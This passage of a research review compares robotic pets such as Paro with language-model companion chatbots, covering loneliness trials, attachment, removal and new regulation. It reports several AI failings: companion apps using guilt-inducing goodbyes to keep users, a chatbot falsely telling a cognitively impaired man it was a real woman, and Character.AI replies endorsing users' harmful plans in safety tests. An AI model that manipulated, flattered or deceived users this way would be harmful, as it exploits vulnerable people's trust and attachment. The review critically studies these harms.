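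Matching people on their past posts helps, but it doesn't control for why someone joined a Replika forum that week. The date of a first post also doesn't show when the person started using Replika. Some people may have begun posting because their companion had changed or their lives had got worse, and their language would then have become sadder without Replika being the original cause.

### What the apps do when users leave

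De Freitas and two colleagues audited how six companion apps responded when users said goodbye, and found that five used guilt or similar tactics to keep users from leaving. (De Freitas's later review counts only those five.) One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user's wrist. In experiments with people from the general population, such messages significantly increased how much people kept engaging with the chatbot.

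The experiments show that the tactics can draw a few more replies from people who have no particular bond with a chatbot. Those replies do not by themselves show attachment, because someone may answer a guilt-inducing message out of annoyance, curiosity or politeness. The experiments also did not establish whether such messages make people lonelier or reduce their contact with other people over time.

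De Freitas argues that these messages work by making the chatbot seem distressed, so that users feel they should look after it. The American women who borrowed Paro also sometimes felt guilty about neglecting it, although it sent no such messages. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on people who are already attached to the chatbot, and suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. The companies that make the apps have a financial reason to use the tactics either way, because they typically make money from engagement.

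### When a companion changes or disappears

Users can also lose a chatbot companion when its maker changes it. De Freitas reports that after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. OpenAI's change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also caused a backlash, but Replika users sounded more like they were bereaved. With both products, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

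In a separate survey, Replika users imagined losing various things. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only the loss of a beloved pet would be worse. This suggests they expected to feel more than a customer's disappointment. But people do not always predict grief well, as the robot loans showed, and those who kept using Replika were probably among the most attached.

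In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum about AI partners. Coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes. The posts show that users' grief can be real and intense, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Users who hardly noticed an update had little reason to write about it, and a post about a lost partner is more likely to become popular than a post about one who has barely changed.

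Some attachment may transfer to a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of the chatbot grew closer to their views of their own companions. Such a transfer could make losing a companion easier to bear. However, the participants still had their own companions, and someone who has just lost one may not want a substitute.

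The best removal trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (roughly 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the *p*-value). That group also met more people in person and felt more supported, but their general mood and time spent working did not change significantly. Some people reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI.

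Two weeks after the ban ended, the same group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, although the groups' recorded ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly. Perhaps its members had got used to asking people for help. Other explanations are harder to dismiss because the trial was not blinded. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and the two-week group could earn $80 for doing so, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the main trial's final survey, though adjusting for this gave similar results.

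This is reassuring about losing an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence about losing a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who could not bear to. The Osaka removal study had a similar gap, since it left out the people who bought a robot to avoid losing theirs.

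### Why the trials and the panels disagree

In the trials, researchers found little harm on average when they assigned people to use chatbots for short periods, but the panel studies linked long, voluntary use to worse outcomes. One likely reason is that people who choose a companion may already be lonelier than those assigned one. In support of this, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Their lower wellbeing may have come from using the chatbot or from having few friends.

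Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use mattered more. This also points towards selection, but problematic use partly results from using a chatbot. If heavy use makes people lonely by becoming problematic, a statistical model that treats use and problematic use as separate factors could understate the harm.

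Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to give up AI for two weeks, so selection cannot easily explain their result. But because most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, the trial is stronger evidence of displacement by AI assistants than of harm from companionship.

The amount of use could matter too. Trials typically asked for five or ten minutes a day, while the average Character.AI user in the panel study reported around half an hour. Some people spent more than three hours a day, which could leave little time for friends. The association between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with lonelier people choosing to use the chatbot more. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping.

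Participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This suggests that harm may take time to develop, as people gradually stop asking others for help. Kirk and colleagues saw attachment increase within a month, but a friendship may take much longer to fade. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

These explanations have been little tested among older or cognitively impaired people. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British census, so it must have included some older adults, but the effects in the table are averages across all ages. The participants in the student trial were young, and nobody in Zhang and colleagues' second survey was over 66. None of these studies specifically recruited people with cognitive impairment, and few people with more than mild dementia could have kept up with the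 daily tasks and online questionnaires.

A better trial would recruit people who already want a companion and randomly assign some to start now and others to wait a year. It would also randomly assign daily time limits. If selection explains everything, the people who wait should end up just as lonely as those who start at once. If the amount of use matters, people with longer daily limits should do worse. If harm takes time, a gap between the groups should appear only after some months. The main difficulty would be enforcing the wait, since people in the waiting group could download another app.

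## Which robot findings carry over to language-model companions

No one has yet run a long randomised trial of chatbot companions, so the robot studies may be useful evidence about them. Researchers have observed the effects of taking robots away from people, and they have studied very old and confused people, whom the chatbot trials leave out. However, findings about care-home residents holding a furry robot seal may not apply to students using a chatbot app.

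A finding about companion robots carries over to language-model companions if its cause is also present in them. If a robot seal calms residents because it is soft and heavy, the finding gives no reason to expect a chatbot to calm people. If the seal calms residents because it responds to them, a chatbot might calm people too.

A finding that fails this test may still be true of chatbots for another reason, but that would need its own evidence. Researchers often don't know what caused a robot's effect, so some of the conclusions below depend on a guess about the cause.

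### Hours of use

In the Australian trial by Moyle and colleagues, residents who had the working Paro received an average of 25.8 sessions of 15 minutes, or about six and a half hours in ten weeks. That is 5.5 minutes a day, almost the same as the 5.32 minutes a day that participants averaged in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT.

People who choose a companion app spend much longer with it. Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok* gives figures from the online safety company Qustodio, which recorded app use on children's own devices in 2025. Only 1.3% of Australian children used the Character.AI app, but those who did averaged 52 minutes a day. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, Character.AI's chief executive put the average for all its users at 80 minutes a day.

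| Use | Minutes a day | Hours in ten weeks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working Paro in the Australian trial | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT in Fang and colleagues' trial | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| All companion apps, Australian children who used them | 45 | 53 |
| Character.AI, Australian children who used it | 52 | 61 |
| Character.AI, all users, according to the company | 80 | 93 |

The company has a reason to quote a high figure, and some of these averages may count only days when people opened the app. But *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) also gives an average of more than an hour a day for October 2024. The adults in the year-long Character.AI panel study reported about half an hour a day, which is still more than five times the residents' average with the seal.

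The Australian residents showed no clear harm after the seal sessions ended, but the sessions totaled only six and a half hours. We would expect the same result even if a hundred hours were harmful, so it does not carry over to heavy chatbot users.

The ChatGPT trial has the same weakness. Its heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, about half the average for the Australian children on Character.AI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), another report on this trial, found that socialising fell and emotional dependence rose significantly among the heaviest users. If heavy use caused those changes, the trial covered only the lower end of the range of daily use that can cause them.

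Some robot users had much more contact with their robots. In Cornwall, the average recorded session with a robotic cat or dog lasted 3.9 hours, and in Osaka the talking robot RoBoHoN greeted its users from morning to night. Those studies were smaller or less rigorous than the Australian trial, but they are the better comparison for amount of contact.

### Alone or in company

Most care-home residents who met a robot did so in a shared room or because somebody brought it to them. Even in the Australian trial, where the assistant left each resident alone with the seal, the sessions took place wherever the resident was that afternoon, and some neighbours kept handling the seal.

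People usually use chatbots alone. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika, who talked to it every day, for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or before going to sleep. A robotic seal on someone's lap prompts people nearby to ask about it, but a colleague walking past a Replika user would just see someone looking at a phone.

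People who use a companion alone also lose the protection of having others nearby who can notice a problem. Staff saw the Irish resident repeatedly getting up to fetch milk for her robotic pet, and they stopped her. When a chatbot user who is alone starts acting on a false belief, nobody else will know unless she tells them or they read her messages.

The contrast has exceptions. The people in Osaka mostly lived alone with their robots, and a care home could put a talking device in the lounge. The important factor is where and with whom someone uses the device, and a companion on a phone is easy to use alone.

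### A body to touch

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same character on a screen. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were physically present than when a screen showed the same robot or an animated version. People responded similarly to a robot shown on screen and an animated character. Being in the room therefore seems to matter more than having a robot's body, though Li tallied the direction of the results without measuring their size.

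Whether older people engage more with a physical robot than with an on-screen one may depend on how well the conversation goes. In *The Effects of Physically Embodied Multiple Conversation Robots on the Elderly*, Nishio, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2021) had 40 people aged 65 to 84 talk with either a pair of small humanoid robots or same-sized animations of them. The robots asked about childhood, travel, health and hopes for the future. When the robots recognised the answers well enough to reply sensibly, people engaged more with the physical robots than with the animations. However, the researchers grouped the conversations by how well they had gone, so the people in the successful group may have been clearer or more willing speakers.

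A screen can also have advantages. Nishio and colleagues cite an experiment in which students engaged more with a physical robot but told it less about their embarrassing behaviour than they told a robot on a screen. If the same holds for chatbots, people could confide in them more than in robots, and confiding is one way that people become close.

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, randomly assigned 60 adults to talk with either the humanoid robot Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop about a fictional young woman who needed help. Both devices ran GPT-4o. The robot and the chatbot did not differ significantly in how much people liked or trusted them, how empathetic they seemed, or how many hours people offered to volunteer. With 30 people per device and one short conversation each, the experiment would probably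 have missed any difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, had 38 students do therapy exercises for 15 days with a small crocheted robot, a text chatbot using the same language model, or ordinary worksheets. Psychological distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheets but not with the chatbot. The largest fall was with the worksheets, which have neither a body nor a language model, so the results don't clearly favor a physical body.

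The chatbot group had also started with lower anxiety than the robot group, so it had less room to improve. In addition, the robot spoke its replies, while the chatbot only displayed them. The estimated fall in distress was 8.8 points with the robot (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 17.5) and 1.7 with the chatbot (−11.3 to 14.6). These ranges overlap so much that the two effects may not differ.

None of these experiments let people stroke the machine, which is most of what residents do with Paro. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020) applied painful heat to the forearms of 83 healthy young adults. Among the 63 in the Paro group, average ratings of strong pain were 5.1 out of 10 before the robot was brought in, 4.1 when it was in the room and 3.1 when they touched it. Ratings also fell somewhat in a group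 that never saw Paro, so repetition explains part of the improvement. It does not explain why touching Paro helped more than having it nearby, because the researchers varied the order of those two conditions.

A follow-up, *Interaction Matters* (Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek, 2022), compared touching a working Paro with touching a switched-off one, which the researchers did not describe to participants as a robot. Strong pain fell by a similar amount with both. Mild pain fell by 1.3 points with the working Paro and only 0.2 with the switched-off one. The pain came from heat applied to students' arms, which is very different from distress in dementia, but the pattern resembles the Australian results for agitation. Part of the comfort seems to come from having something soft to hold, which a chatbot cannot offer.

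Pooled data on loneliness don't settle how much a robot's body matters. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pet robots and voice assistants, but the confidence interval runs from about one standard deviation in favour of the pets to about one in favour of the assistants, so a large advantage for either remains possible.

### Speech

A robotic seal cannot give advice, flatter, argue or claim to be in love, so a resident must come up with any false beliefs about it herself. A chatbot can make false claims about itself, as Meta's did when it told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman.

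A language-model companion can also endorse a false belief that the user already has. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran nine invented users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. In most of these, the chatbot sympathetically mirrored and supported a user's risky plan or harmful belief. It was seldom hostile. The researchers designed the scenarios to test safety, so harmful replies are probably far rarer in ordinary chats, but Paro gives none at all because it doesn't speak.

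De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features that may strengthen attachment. In his classification, AI companions have two features that pets lack: they seem to understand people's feelings, and they affirm people's point of view. Both depend largely on language. The comparison offers a theory of why people might bond strongly with chatbots, including causes of attachment missing from the pet-robot studies, but it doesn't measure how strongly people bond with them.

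The talking robots are a closer but still partial match for language-model companions. RoBoHoN followed fixed rules and often misunderstood people, yet some users told it their troubles. This suggests that people can become attached without fluent conversation, but it does not show how much more attached fluent conversation would make them.

### Paying for the device or for the hours

A care home buys the robotic seal Paro once, so the manufacturer earns the same amount whether residents hold it every day or it spends most of the year in a cupboard.

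A companion app often earns more when people keep using it. In a March 2026 reply to a Google Play review, the company behind *Character AI* said that advertising helps keep the app free and offered a subscription to anyone who wanted fewer interruptions. The app can show people more advertisements if they spend more time in it.

Some design features fit this incentive. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests language models using conversations from an internal companion app, which had daily streaks, mini-games and a companion with moods and outfits. The companion spoke first on 217 of 430 active days, slightly more often than the user did.

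A companion can start a conversation for reasons other than keeping someone hooked. ElliQ and RoBoHoN also spoke first, and many lonely people would welcome it. A streak is harder to defend as care, because it rewards someone for coming back whether or not she needed to. De Freitas and his colleagues found guilt-inducing goodbyes in most of the apps they audited, and these are even harder to defend. The seal studies cannot show how such features affect people over months, because the robot seals didn't have them.

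Robots and language-model companions don't always differ in how they are funded. RoBoHoN depends on remote servers that someone has to keep paying for, and a public agency supplies ElliQ to older people in New York. A company would have less reason to prolong conversations with its language-model companion if a health service paid a fixed fee for it than if the companion were a free app.

### Age and dementia

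Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, most of them Generation Z or younger, according to The Decoder. In Australian care homes, the average resident with dementia is in her eighties. A teenager can usually remember that a chatbot is a machine and can delete it without help. She may also have decades of friendships still to form, so losing practice with people could harm her more than it would harm a resident of 87.

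A recent survey partly fills the gap between these groups. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) covers 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, 168 of whom used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, the users scored 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.7 among those with relatively many.

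Among the users, however, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. The researchers counted distress when the system was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations as signs of dependence. Use and dependence had opposite associations with loneliness, which is a good reason not to treat every regular user as dependent.

The survey cannot show that AI made anyone more or less lonely, because participants answered it only once and were not a random sample of the population. Lonely people may rely more on a chatbot, and sociable people may be more willing to try one. The participants also lived in the community, so the survey provides little evidence about residents with severe dementia.

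### Five findings judged

| Finding | Its likely cause | Is the cause present with a chatbot? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switched-off toy also gives comfort | Softness, weight, novelty and a visit from the person who brings it | Only the novelty | Does not carry over |
| Residents talk more to each other | A visible object in a shared room, usually with someone encouraging people to respond | Rarely, when people use a phone alone | Does not carry over to private use, but might to a device in a lounge |
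| People are lonelier after removal | Losing a regular companion when there is little other company | Yes, for isolated people who use a chatbot as a companion | Probably carries over to them, but not to people who use chatbots mainly for work |
| Attachment varies widely | Differences in people's tastes, circumstances and time with the device | Yes | Carries over, but the proportions do not |
| Consent needs renewing | Nobody can predict how attached a person will become, and people with dementia may forget or change their minds | The unpredictability is present, but most users do not have dementia | Carries over, partly for different reasons |

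In De Freitas's experiments, companion apps relieved loneliness for a while, mostly because users felt heard. A switched-off robot seal can't hear anyone, so its success seems to have a different cause. Evidence on whether chatbots comfort people should therefore come from experiments with chatbots.

It is least clear whether the findings on removal carry over. Loneliness rose after the Osaka researchers took RoBoHoN away, but fell when Zhao and colleagues paid Americans to give up AI for two weeks. The transfer test helps reconcile these results, because most of the Americans used ChatGPT as a productivity tool, while most of the people in Osaka lived alone and had a robot that wished them good night.

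Chatbot users draw a similar distinction. In surveys that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent their suicide. Self-reports cannot prove that it did, but a company that shuts down such an app should assume that a few users may be in serious danger.

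Attachment to chatbots probably varies at least as much as attachment to robots. Most of the people whom Guingrich and Graziano assigned to Replika stopped using it after the trial, while other users have grieved when an update changed their companion. The proportions of people who became attached in the robot studies can't be applied to chatbots, because researchers chose who would get a robot, whereas most chatbot users seek one out. People may also tire of chatbots at a different speed. Some of the American women who borrowed Paro got bored because it was predictable, and a language model can give far more varied responses. Even so, the warmest chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost some of their appeal within a month.

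Chatbots raise a consent problem that Paro did not, because a company can change a chatbot's personality overnight, while the robot seal behaves much the same from month to month. After such a change, a user may have a different companion from the one she agreed to, even if her own feelings and understanding have not changed.

### Would a talking companion displace more people than a pet robot?

Displacement is the hardest finding to transfer, partly because nobody has properly measured it in care homes. The causes also point in both directions.

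A companion that talks can do more of what people do for each other than a robotic pet can. Someone with a robotic cat still has to find a person to discuss a frightening diagnosis with, but a chatbot will discuss it at any hour. In an American survey of 1,060 teenagers that De Freitas summarises, a third had at least once discussed a serious or important matter with an AI companion instead of a person. Some of them may have had nobody they trusted, but others passed over a parent or friend who would have listened.

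Someone who spends eighty minutes a day with a chatbot has less time for other things, although those minutes may replace television or TikTok rather than time with friends. A device that keeps a conversation going by itself is also a more practical replacement for care home staff than Paro, which often needs a carer to help residents respond to it.

De Freitas suggests that people may neglect each other because they are busy looking after the AI, rather than because it has satisfied their wish for company. If he is right, a pet robot could also displace people, since residents and borrowers have worried about leaving their robots alone or hungry, although a pet robot cannot beg its owner to stay as a language-model companion can.

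There are also reasons to expect chatbots to displace less human contact. Most people who use them decide for themselves whom to see, whereas a care home can give a resident a robotic cat and send staff to her room less often. A chatbot can also help people get along with each other, for instance by suggesting how to end a quarrel. In the same survey of teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction, though the survey did not measure whether they then talked to people more.

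Isolated people may have little human contact for an AI companion to displace. Chen and colleagues found the largest difference in loneliness among older people with the fewest human ties, which fits the idea that AI fills a gap in human contact. In the Tokyo trial, a talking robot with human-written replies made no clear difference to people's contact with friends and relatives.

On balance, a conversational companion seems more likely than a pet robot to displace human contact when its users are free to choose. It meets more of the needs that people meet, for many more hours, and usually with nobody else present. The effect on the average user may still be small. In Zhang and colleagues' panel study, more intensive use was associated with only slightly less time spent with people in person.

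In care homes, whether a companion adds to human contact or replaces it depends more on staffing than on the device, because a home can use either a robot or a language-model companion to fill unavoidable gaps or to justify fewer staff visits.

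## Safeguards from care homes and the new rules for companion chatbots

In care homes, the main safeguard on a companion robot is usually the person who brings it. She decides who might enjoy it, notices when a resident has had enough, and takes it away. Someone who chats with a companion app has nobody in this role, and lawmakers have begun requiring companies to make their software do parts of that job.

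### What carers and researchers do

Researchers developed most of the care-home safeguards for their own robot trials or recommended them afterwards. None of the trials discussed so far assigned some homes to follow a safeguard and others to do without it, so the support for each safeguard comes from experience and common sense.

Staff usually start by choosing which residents get a robot. The Irish nursing-home staff and managers whom Koh and colleagues interviewed all agreed that a pet robot should suit the resident's life history and taste in animals. One added that the robot had to look like the real animal, especially for someone with dementia, although a lifelike robot is easier to mistake for a living pet. These are opinions about good practice, and most of the interviewees had never used a pet robot. The reanalysis of the Australian Paro trial recommended the robotic seal only for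 people with low or moderate agitation, but the reanalysis had no comparison group.

Short scheduled sessions come from trial protocols. Researchers gave residents fifteen minutes, half an hour or an hour with Paro, presumably in part because a trial needs everyone to get a similar amount of time with the robot. No trial compared short sessions with long ones. Symptoms improved in a Cornwall trial where some residents kept a robotic cat or dog day and night, but the trial was too weak to show that unlimited access is safe.

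Having a trained person introduce and collect the robot is also a research practice. Observers in France and Denmark found that the robots often had little effect without such a person, which is good evidence that the person makes them more effective. The evidence that having one prevents harm comes from individual incidents, such as when Irish staff stopped a resident from repeatedly getting up to fetch milk for her robotic pet.

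Researchers also seek a resident's assent at each session and stop if she is distressed. A German project extended this idea to the robot's design. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) describes a service robot, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 80 kg, that engineers programmed for group therapy with people with dementia. Ten to twelve people, including a nurse, a therapist, an ethicist and one resident with dementia, met four times over two years. At the last two meetings, they watched clips of the robot at work and held up a green, yellow or red card to show whether they wanted to keep, change or drop each function. The moderator always asked for the resident's opinion.

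One resident cannot represent everyone with dementia, and the relative the researchers recruited never managed to attend. Still, a person with dementia had a direct say in what the robot did, which few chatbot users have. The group wanted the robot to be useful without irritating or agitating anyone, and wanted the project to respect what residents and their proxies decided about taking part and sharing data.

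That last point covers two more safeguards, informing families and limiting data. Researchers inform families when asking them for proxy consent, while in ordinary care it is up to the staff. Limits on data are mostly a recommendation from clinicians and researchers. Some members of the German group agreed to take part only if nobody recorded the meetings.

The Australian researchers recommend never using Paro in place of staff time, but a home could ignore this without anyone noticing, because nobody counts the minutes staff spend with each resident. Hygiene depends on daily practice, and one Danish home lost a Paro when someone put it in a washing machine. Cleaning is easy to check, though, because a swab shows whether it worked.

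The Osaka researchers saw that some people were distressed after a robot left, and they recommend planning for removal. Staff in some Irish homes gradually withdrew robots from residents whose routines had suffered. Gradual withdrawal seems kinder than sudden removal, but no study described here compared the two.

The clearest written guidance is a principle from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a research funder, quoted in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*: "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". This rules out exploitation but not the illusion itself, so it would permit a robotic seal that squeals when someone strokes it. The same paper cites a warning by Huber and colleagues that a company could exploit people's attachment to influence what they buy, how they live and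 whom they see.

There is no penalty for breaking the principle, and no one has measured whether it changed how companies design robots. A binding rule matters more for chatbots because companion apps often earn more from longer conversations.

### China's rules for all ages

China has gone furthest in regulating dependency itself. According to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), the draft rules its internet regulator published in December 2025 targeted addiction and other psychological harms. Five agencies adopted the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July.

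The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality and ways of thinking and communicating, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and similar tools are exempt. The Measures probably don't cover a robotic seal, because it imitates an animal, but they could well cover a talking doll like Hyodol. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes a full translation.

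Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. They may not pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships, and they may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When someone asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly, which would rule out the guilt-inducing farewells that researchers found in several companion apps. These rules cover users of every age.

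The service must remind users to watch the time after two hours of continuous use. This threshold is so high that the average Character.AI user, who spends 80 minutes a day on the platform by the company's count, would never see the reminder. Neither would someone who chats for 110 minutes every morning and again every evening.

If a provider finds signs of overdependence, it must display a prominent reminder that AI is generating the conversation. This addresses deception more than dependency, because most people who feel they can't do without a companion app already know that it is software. Someone with dementia may not know, but may also forget the reminder within minutes.

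The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), also prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. The agencies later dropped this ban, according to Geopolitechs, and Article 15, on older users, does not contain it in a second full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The article now requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings about risks and prompt answers to requests for help. For minors, however, the agencies added a ban on virtual relatives and partners, where the draft had allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent.

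The agencies may have wanted to avoid blocking a market they also promote. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) notes that the Measures encourage companionship services for older people. It is also unclear what the ban would have covered, since Hyodol, for example, talks like an affectionate grandchild without impersonating anyone's actual grandchild.

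But the ban addressed a real danger. A woman with dementia might mistake a simulated son for her own, follow its advice about money and wonder less why her actual son never phones. A narrower ban on imitating living relatives would have prevented that confusion and still allowed a doll like Hyodol.

The draft required emergency contacts at registration only for minors and older users. The final text requires providers to collect necessary information, such as age, guardian or emergency contact, from users of all ages. If a user faces a major financial loss, or is clearly in a crisis that threatens life or health, the provider must step in and promptly reach the guardian or emergency contact. The agencies removed a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide.

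The fines are modest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which threatens a large company much more than the fine does. The law firm thinks the Measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

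### Protection that ends at eighteen

American states have concentrated on children and on suicide. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Operators must also have protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. They must remind users to take a break every three hours, but only users they know to be minors.

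The "reasonable person" test works poorly for people with dementia. If a cartoonish character wouldn't fool an ordinary adult, the company doesn't have to disclose that it is artificial, even though a confused user may fully believe it is real.

New York has two laws on companion chatbots. The older one took effect in November 2025 and requires protocols for users in crisis, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. It also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI, the Hudson Valley Post reports. Both requirements cover adults and children.

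The newer law, S9051B, is much stricter, but its protections are for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, claiming a personal relationship with the user, flattery, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

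A company may offer these features only to users it has verified are 18 or over. Until regulations say otherwise, it can't accept a user's word that she is an adult. Oddly, a woman with dementia keeps the safer version if she can't complete the age check, but if her grandson helps her pass it, the chatbot may tell her that it is alive and loves her.

Extending all twelve prohibitions to adults would cause other problems. One forbids unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and another forbids using personal information from an earlier session. ElliQ, which New York supplies to older people, would lose much of its purpose if it couldn't ask a widow how she was feeling or remember her husband's name the next morning.

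The law counts a chatbot's output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". The legislature could write a similar test for adults with cognitive impairment, which might suit them better because it would avoid the weakness of California's reasonable-person standard.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is also meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Platforms would have to build safety into their design, and children under 13 could not open social media accounts, LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. She gave emotional dependence as a reason, though adults can become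 dependent too.

### What an adult with dementia can rely on

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), researchers at the European Parliament, write that the EU has no specific framework for AI companions, though the AI Act and the laws on digital services and data protection may apply. Article 5 of the AI Act, the most relevant provision, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, if this materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect.

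This is close to a legally binding version of the EPSRC principle, and dementia would very probably count as a disability. Thongbue Wongbandue, the cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, died after setting off to meet a chatbot. In Europe, his family could point to his vulnerability, his changed course of action and his death. The company might reply that it did not know about his stroke and that the chatbot flirted with everyone. A court would have to decide whether that still amounts to exploiting his disability.

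Dependency that develops slowly would be much harder to bring under Article 5. If a woman with early dementia gradually stopped going to her lunch club because she preferred talking to her chatbot, her lawyers would have to show that the chatbot caused this, exploited her condition and did significant harm. Article 5 also does not require reminders, emergency contacts or notice before a service closes.

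Just Security finds no statute in the United States against inducing dependency in adults. Laws due to take effect in Oregon and Washington in January 2027 prohibit messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. General consumer law may fill part of the gap. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Such lawsuits can compensate people and deter companies, but they usually come after the harm.

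S9051B would not have covered Wongbandue even if it had been in force, because he was an adult and the law does not apply to someone using a chatbot from outside New York. China's Measures would have required the company to tell him he was talking to AI, but his chat already had such a notice and it did not protect him.

The table sets each care-home safeguard beside its nearest equivalent for chatbots.

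| In care homes | For chatbots | Protection for an adult with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suitable residents | Age checks in New York; no virtual relatives or partners for minors in China | None, because these rules do not consider cognitive impairment |
| Short scheduled sessions | Reminders after two hours of continuous use in China and every three hours in New York | Weak, since she may ignore or forget them |
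| A trained person introduces and collects the robot | None | None |
| Stopping at signs of distress | Crisis protocols in California and New York; soothing messages and intervention in China | Mostly in emergencies |
| Never replacing staff visits | Chinese providers may not aim to replace social contact | None if a care home cuts the visits |
| Informing families | Emergency contacts in China | Only in emergencies |
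| Hygiene | None, and an app needs none | Not applicable |
| Data limits | Chinese limits on sharing conversations and training models on sensitive data | Partial, because she may not understand what she consents to |
| Planning for removal | Advance notice in China where possible, with no minimum period | Weak |
| Not exploiting illusions of emotion | China's ban on emotional manipulation; Article 5 in the EU; S9051B for minors | Depends on enforcement in China and on significant harm in the EU |

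### Nobody in the room

Most of the other safeguards in care homes depend on a trained person, who has no counterpart in the new rules for companion chatbots. A carer who sees a resident turn away from a robot can take the robot away, ask what is wrong and tell the next shift. With an on-screen reminder, the user has to notice the problem and act on it, which is difficult for someone whose memory and judgement are failing.

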